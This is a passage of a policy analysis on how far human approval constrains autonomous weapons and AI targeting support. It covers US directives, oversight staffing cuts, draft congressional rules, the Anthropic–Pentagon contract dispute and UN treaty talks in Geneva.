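Lawyers also review the weapons themselves. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty but requires similar reviews under its own policy. Israel and Turkey have not joined it either, while China and Russia have. Members don't have to submit their reviews to anyone, and they rarely publish them.

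Testing requirements also limit autonomous engagement. When engineers add a new operating state to a fielded weapon, the directive provides for additional tests of how the weapon behaves in that state, as directed by the Pentagon's operational test office. This would presumably apply if a weapon that used to need an operator's approval to attack gained a mode in which it attacks unless the operator vetoes it. A thorough test could also find hazards like the one the Patriot battalion encountered in 2003, when readying a launcher in automatic mode was enough to fire it.

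Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. A weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill their own troops or widen a war they are trying to contain. After the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft, the Air Force insisted on approving each launch. More recently, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and senior commanders disagreed in public about how much human control lethal AI needs, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Pentagon's Battlefield AI Dispute Pits Hegseth Against Military Commanders on Human Control* (2026). The article summarizes an Associated Press report on a special operations conference and is too brief to show how much their views differed.

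Fear of punishment is probably a weaker motive. Commanders can be criminally liable for unlawful orders and for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but a mistaken strike rarely leads to prosecution. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members and brought no criminal charges. It disciplined nobody for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

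Liability can also encourage nominal approval, because a commander who worries about blame has a reason to record someone as the approver but not necessarily to give that person enough time to examine the target.

### How durable the American brakes have been

The directive has stayed in force through three changes of president. The Obama administration issued it in 2012, and the Department of Defense amended it in May 2017, during Trump's first term (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). When the Biden administration revised it in 2023, the official in charge called the result "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

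The directive has a respectable record, but it faced little pressure for much of its history. If no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, the Pentagon gave up almost nothing by keeping the rule. The years since 2022 have been a better test, because the war in Ukraine has shown that jamming can cut remotely piloted drones off from their operators, which makes autonomy more attractive. Just Security reports no public evidence that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

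By official accounts, humans also continued to approve strikes throughout the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which American forces struck more than 12,000 targets. This shows that an army can keep human approval even when it strikes at a very high tempo. But Iran could not punish a delay of a few minutes as severely as China might.

The rules for individual strikes have changed more often. Trump loosened the Obama administration's rules for counterterrorism strikes in 2017, shortly before Maven reached Somalia. Biden had tightened them by 2022, and Trump loosened them again in 2025. Governments can therefore restore restrictions they have relaxed, so not every step is permanent. But these restrictions may last only as long as a presidency.

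The clearest evidence that these limits have weakened comes from changes to oversight offices. In February 2025, Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and said he did not want them to be "roadblocks". In May he cut the operational test office to 46 people, about half its former size. The Pentagon also cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and those cuts were later mentioned in accounts of the Minab school strike.

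These changes leave in place the person who approves a strike, but give that person fewer specialists to consult. They also leave the Pentagon with fewer people to question a proposal for a more autonomous weapon. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asks whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has any staff dedicated to civilian harm (Gallego, 2026). The group works on autonomous weapons, so the answer would show whether that expertise is present where developers make design choices.

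Hegseth has also told the department to accept fewer restrictions. On 9 January 2026 he ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth created a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems in the summer.

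Counter-drone guidance is one example of this pressure. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November meant to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons. If officials delay or deny a request to use these weapons, they must record that decision as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force.

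Faster approval may well be justified, since unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases. Also, many counter-drone weapons are jammers or need a person to fire them. But the memo discourages reviewers from objecting. The reporting rule Vincent describes covers delays and denials but not hasty approvals, so a lawyer or safety officer who asks for another week now risks having the delay reported. Reviewers of individual targets face much the same imbalance.

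The corrected memo still sends legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel, but through the task force's own legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. It also drops a sentence about coordinating a fielding review with that deputy's help. The Pentagon did not explain the change, which may be only an administrative correction.

### Israel, China, Russia and Turkey

**Israel** has had the radar-hunting Harpy since the early 1990s. Its stated policy for strikes on people in Gaza requires an independent check of each target, but the testimony about Lavender contradicts this. According to the Lieber Institute, commanders reportedly accepted up to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking Hamas target. If so, there was still a procedure for estimating civilian harm, but the limit was so high that it stopped few strikes.

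**China** has said at the UN talks that it would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its 2022 proposal defines these very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A munition with a working abort button would not be prohibited, even if nobody used the button. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is hardly any combat practice to compare with the policy.

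**Russia** says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets when it has no radio link. The description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has examined Russian weapons closely but serves one side in the war. The reported capability is not evidence of how often the V2U has attacked without an operator.

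**Turkey**, a NATO member, has endorsed the alliance's principles for responsible AI, which include the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. It has no well-known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. According to a 2021 UN report, Turkish Kargu-2 drones may have been used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says that a person carries out its strike missions. Even if STM is right about the design, a manufacturer has limited control over how foreign buyers use its drones.

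Reported cases involving Israel, Russia and Turkey are hard to reconcile with those countries' public positions. In Gaza, people kept approving targets, and the main complaint is that they examined them too little. The Russian and Turkish drones may have attacked without any human approval. In both cases, the reported reason for autonomy is the lack of a data link rather than overloaded reviewers.

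### Who can remove each brake

The American brakes differ in how many people would have to agree to loosen them:

| Brake | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|
| Senior review of one weapon | Deputy defense secretary, by waiver |
| Text of Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary or deputy |
| Rules of engagement and strike authority | President, defense secretary, or commanders within delegated limits |
| Number of legal, testing and civilian-harm staff | Mostly the defense secretary |
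| Legal duties of those offices | Congress and the president |
| Law of war | Many states, acting together |
| Use of foreign bases and airspace | Each host government |

Limits that require wide agreement are harder to remove, but an official can often weaken them in practice. Hegseth halved the staff of the operational test office, even though Congress established it by law. The president can replace the services' top lawyers, although the law bars officials from interfering with their independent advice. No government can repeal the law of war by itself, but each mostly judges the legality of its own strikes.

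Host governments are an exception, because Washington does not control whether they restrict American bases or flights. According to DefenseScoop, Gallego warned that an accident with a hastily fielded autonomous weapon could lead allies to impose such restrictions. An adversary might try to provoke an accident to bring them about. The restrictions would matter most in the Pacific, where American forces depend on bases in allied countries.

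The table leaves out professional habits because nobody can abolish them with a memo. They can still weaken, as they did among Patriot crews. Officers trained to question software may keep doing so after a rule changes, but only until a new generation has learned the job differently.

The senior review is the only one of these limits designed specifically for weapons that attack without human approval. Three officials must approve such a weapon, but a single official can waive the review. The fiscal 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress does not have to agree to it.

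## Can legislatures, suppliers or treaties prevent the step?

The Pentagon can loosen most of its own limits on autonomous engagement without anyone else's consent, so people who want firmer limits have sought them elsewhere. Congress can pass a law, a company can refuse to supply software for certain uses, and governments can agree on a treaty. People tried all three in 2026, but none had succeeded by early December.

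### Congress and the defense bill

On 11 March 2026, eleven days after the missile strike on the school at Minab, Senators Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine, Elizabeth Warren, Brian Schatz, Chuck Schumer and others wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the bombing and other civilian casualties in Iran. ARI cites their letter in asking whether analysts can really assess AI targeting recommendations and intervene. A letter doesn't oblige anyone to answer, and members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July. At the hearing Oliverio reported on, held on 16 September, witnesses warned that human approval may not ensure control.

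Congress has more power through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft adopts the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09 and specifies some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses.

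If this became law, a defense secretary could no longer abolish the review by rewriting a directive. But weapons with a human on the loop largely fit the draft's rules on supervision. A launcher that fires unless its operator objects within 30 seconds lets the operator supervise, intervene and take over, so the draft would probably allow an army to replace approval with a veto. The draft looks like a bigger obstacle to a drone that keeps seeking targets after losing its radio link, because nobody can then supervise or stop it.

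The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's interest in autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Testing would fall to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds this year.

The draft applies to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it seems to go further than the directive, though how much decision support it covers will depend on the definitions in the final text. Its record-keeping requirement could be its most useful part for targeting software. After a strike like the one at Minab, investigators could check whether software or a person had put the building on the target list, and from what data.

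The committee's draft bans the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for recommendations. It leaves out the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Most of the text came from Democrats, including Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July in protest at the war in Iran. Human control of weapons was therefore not what held up the bill. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 and planned to attach a disputed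 voting law to it. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to put AI safeguards in the bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

Even if the provisions pass, Congress can drop them later, because it rewrites defense policy every year. It can withhold money from a department that ignores the law, but it has to find out first, and much of what it would need to know is classified.

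### Five seconds to decide

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger*, published in April 2026, proposes a more specific rule. Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Field commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react immediately, which presumably include the guns that protect ships from missiles. ARI wants human approval to be the default and fully autonomous fire an exception for particular missions.

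A five-second delay would be only a small disadvantage to an attacker. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in that time, and a drone already following it can keep doing so.

It would also allow very little scrutiny. The West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds just to identify an aircraft. Someone deciding whether to attack a truck must also consider who is nearby and whether the attack is worth the harm. Even the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza lasted four times as long as ARI's minimum.

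The time needed depends on what the operator already knows. Someone who has watched the truck for half an hour could make a sound decision in five seconds, because they have already done most of the judging. Someone who first sees it when the five seconds begin can do little more than stop an obviously wrong attack, such as one on a friendly vehicle or after a ceasefire. That is useful, but it is much closer to a veto than to a judgement about the target.

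Whether it is literally a veto depends on what the weapon does if nobody answers. ARI's preference for semi-autonomous operation suggests that the weapon should hold its fire, but a law would have to say so. Suppose that an operator answers within five seconds 90% of the time and, having answered, catches only one mistake in five. In the formulas for approval and veto, *p* is then 0.9 and *q* is 0.2:

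- Under approval, a wrongful attack goes ahead with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.
- Under veto, it goes ahead with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 82%.

With an operator who caught four mistakes in five, the figures were 18% and 28%. The choice between approval and veto changes the result by 10 percentage points in both cases, while poor review adds 54. A law that fixes the default but leaves the operator almost no time would therefore address the smaller part of the problem.

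If 100 drones in a swarm find targets at the same moment and their five-second windows all run at once, the operator has a twentieth of a second for each target. A law that specified only a minimum window would permit this.

ARI's proposal would let operational commanders waive the five-second requirement, whereas under Directive 3000.09 only the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. This is the proposal's weakest point because operational commanders are the ones who face a fast opponent, which is where pressure would be greatest according to the on-ramp argument.

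The minimum would not cover decision support either, since it applies only before autonomous engagement, but a second ARI recommendation would. Before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system, the supplier would have to show that the system meets standards for robustness, oversight and explainability, among other things. A standardized document would list the system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. An officer who knew this could treat the model's suggestions in those countries with more suspicion. But the document would soon be out of date if developers changed the software every 90 days, as Maven's did.

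### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon that prohibited the use of its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief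 information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic said that without its restrictions the military might misuse Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how to lawfully use software it had bought. Under Secretary Emil Michael also argued that Anthropic could alter Claude's safeguards and might make Claude stop working. He cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

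A commander does need to know that a supplier can't switch off software in the middle of an operation. But that need concerns reliability of supply, and it would apply just as much to a company with no objection to autonomous weapons.

The courts have divided over the case, partly because the Pentagon acted under two laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the Pentagon's designation under one of them. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion under the other, a 2018 procurement security law. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, and thought Anthropic met that test because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not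 at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

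The Pentagon did not wait for the outcome. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked move to other suppliers. iNews24, a South Korean outlet, relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, somewhat later than planned because so many systems contained it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar has an interest in saying so, since Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which contained Claude.

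According to iNews24, the Pentagon meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Hegseth's order calls for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts generally. A supplier that accepts these terms leaves the limits to the law and Pentagon policy, neither of which requires a person to approve every strike. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes an intimate relationship between the Pentagon and these three companies and Anthropic, based on records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

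A supplier's refusal can therefore delay the government by months if it can turn to another supplier. Google's departure from Project Maven had a similar result, because Palantir then built the targeting map. A refusal by all the leading companies would be harder to get around, but the appeals court's ruling makes joining one riskier for any of them.

Anthropic's ban would also have done little to limit targeting support. The campaign against Iran began two days after the company refused Hegseth's terms, and the military used Claude in it through Maven. By official accounts, people made the final decisions, so this was not autonomous warfare. Even if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms, Claude could have kept doing the same work, however briefly officers looked at its output.

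The ban also would not have covered many autonomous weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link relies on a small image model on board, and some drone makers already have their own such models. A language model supplier has more influence over software that plans attacks or directs swarms by voice command, because its product would be part of the system.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). One of the treaty's five protocols banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so a treaty can stop a weapon before it spreads. But armies had other ways to do what a blinding laser does, whereas many think they will need autonomy to operate despite jamming.

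The UN expert group's draft on lethal autonomous weapons would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the others, for example by limiting where and how long they operate. The main military powers' positions make stricter rules unlikely. Russia holds that existing law is enough, China would ban only a very narrow class of weapons, and the United States wants to keep the required level of human judgement flexible. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls heavily watered down.

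States then met from 16 November for the CCW's Review Conference, to discuss what Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, described as a possible basis for a future agreement. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding one, according to the campaign group's announcement, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Løvold followed the wording as it changed:

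| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
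| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by the end. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier, but by this account Russia held out on the last night. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding. A state that opposes binding rules will still be able to block them at that point.

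Supporters of a treaty could negotiate without the states that object. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty might still discourage manufacturers and allies, but it would not bind the armies closest to fielding autonomous weapons. Members can also leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to withdraw from the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Governments would likely be tempted to leave an autonomous weapons treaty for the same reason, since fear of a fast opponent would make them want to drop human approval.

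Inspection would be difficult as well. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but a launcher set to wait for approval may look the same as one set to fire unless somebody objects, and an army could change the setting after the inspectors left. Records of who approved each engagement would help if states agreed to disclose them.

### Where decision support fits

None of the wording in Geneva would have covered a program at headquarters that only lists targets. Blanchard and Bruun's comparison for SIPRI sets out three ways for governments to respond.

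The talks on autonomous weapons could include decision support. This would make it harder to avoid the rules by adding a person who approves everything. It would also bring in software that many more armies already use, and give governments that oppose any agreement something else to argue about. After November, combining the two seems likely to leave both without rules.

A separate process would let governments concentrate on problems specific to decision support, such as how long a review should take, what the screen should show and how far a commander may rely on a recommendation. It would focus less on bans, so states that oppose a weapons treaty might accept it. Systems that can switch between categories would be difficult to classify. If one set of rules covers a launcher that waits for approval and another covers the same launcher in automatic mode, someone has to decide which applies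 to a launcher that can do both.

The third option is to take no specific approach to decision support. The law of war would still apply to every strike. Armies could improve their own training and procedures without waiting for diplomats, but each army would mostly judge its own conduct.

Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium, which would go further than any of these. Its June briefing leaves out autonomous weapons, so the moratorium is aimed at tools that a treaty on those weapons would miss. It would stop use of the software while governments work out rules, before the software becomes normal. That addresses Volokh's point that people come to accept whatever is already customary.

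It would also require armies to give up something they rely on, while the Pentagon is making Maven permanent. A government that would not accept the word "negotiate" for weapons that hardly anyone admits to having is unlikely to switch off software that its headquarters use every day. Israel and the United States did not pause their use of these tools even against opponents who could not match them, when a pause would have carried little risk.

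A narrower moratorium might have better prospects. Governments could stop using software to nominate individual people as targets, as Lavender reportedly did, but keep using it to find launchers and ships. The testimony from Gaza suggests that errors in nominating people are common and hard for a hurried reviewer to spot. An army that gave up such lists would also lose less of the speed it wants against missiles and artillery than it would under a broader moratorium.
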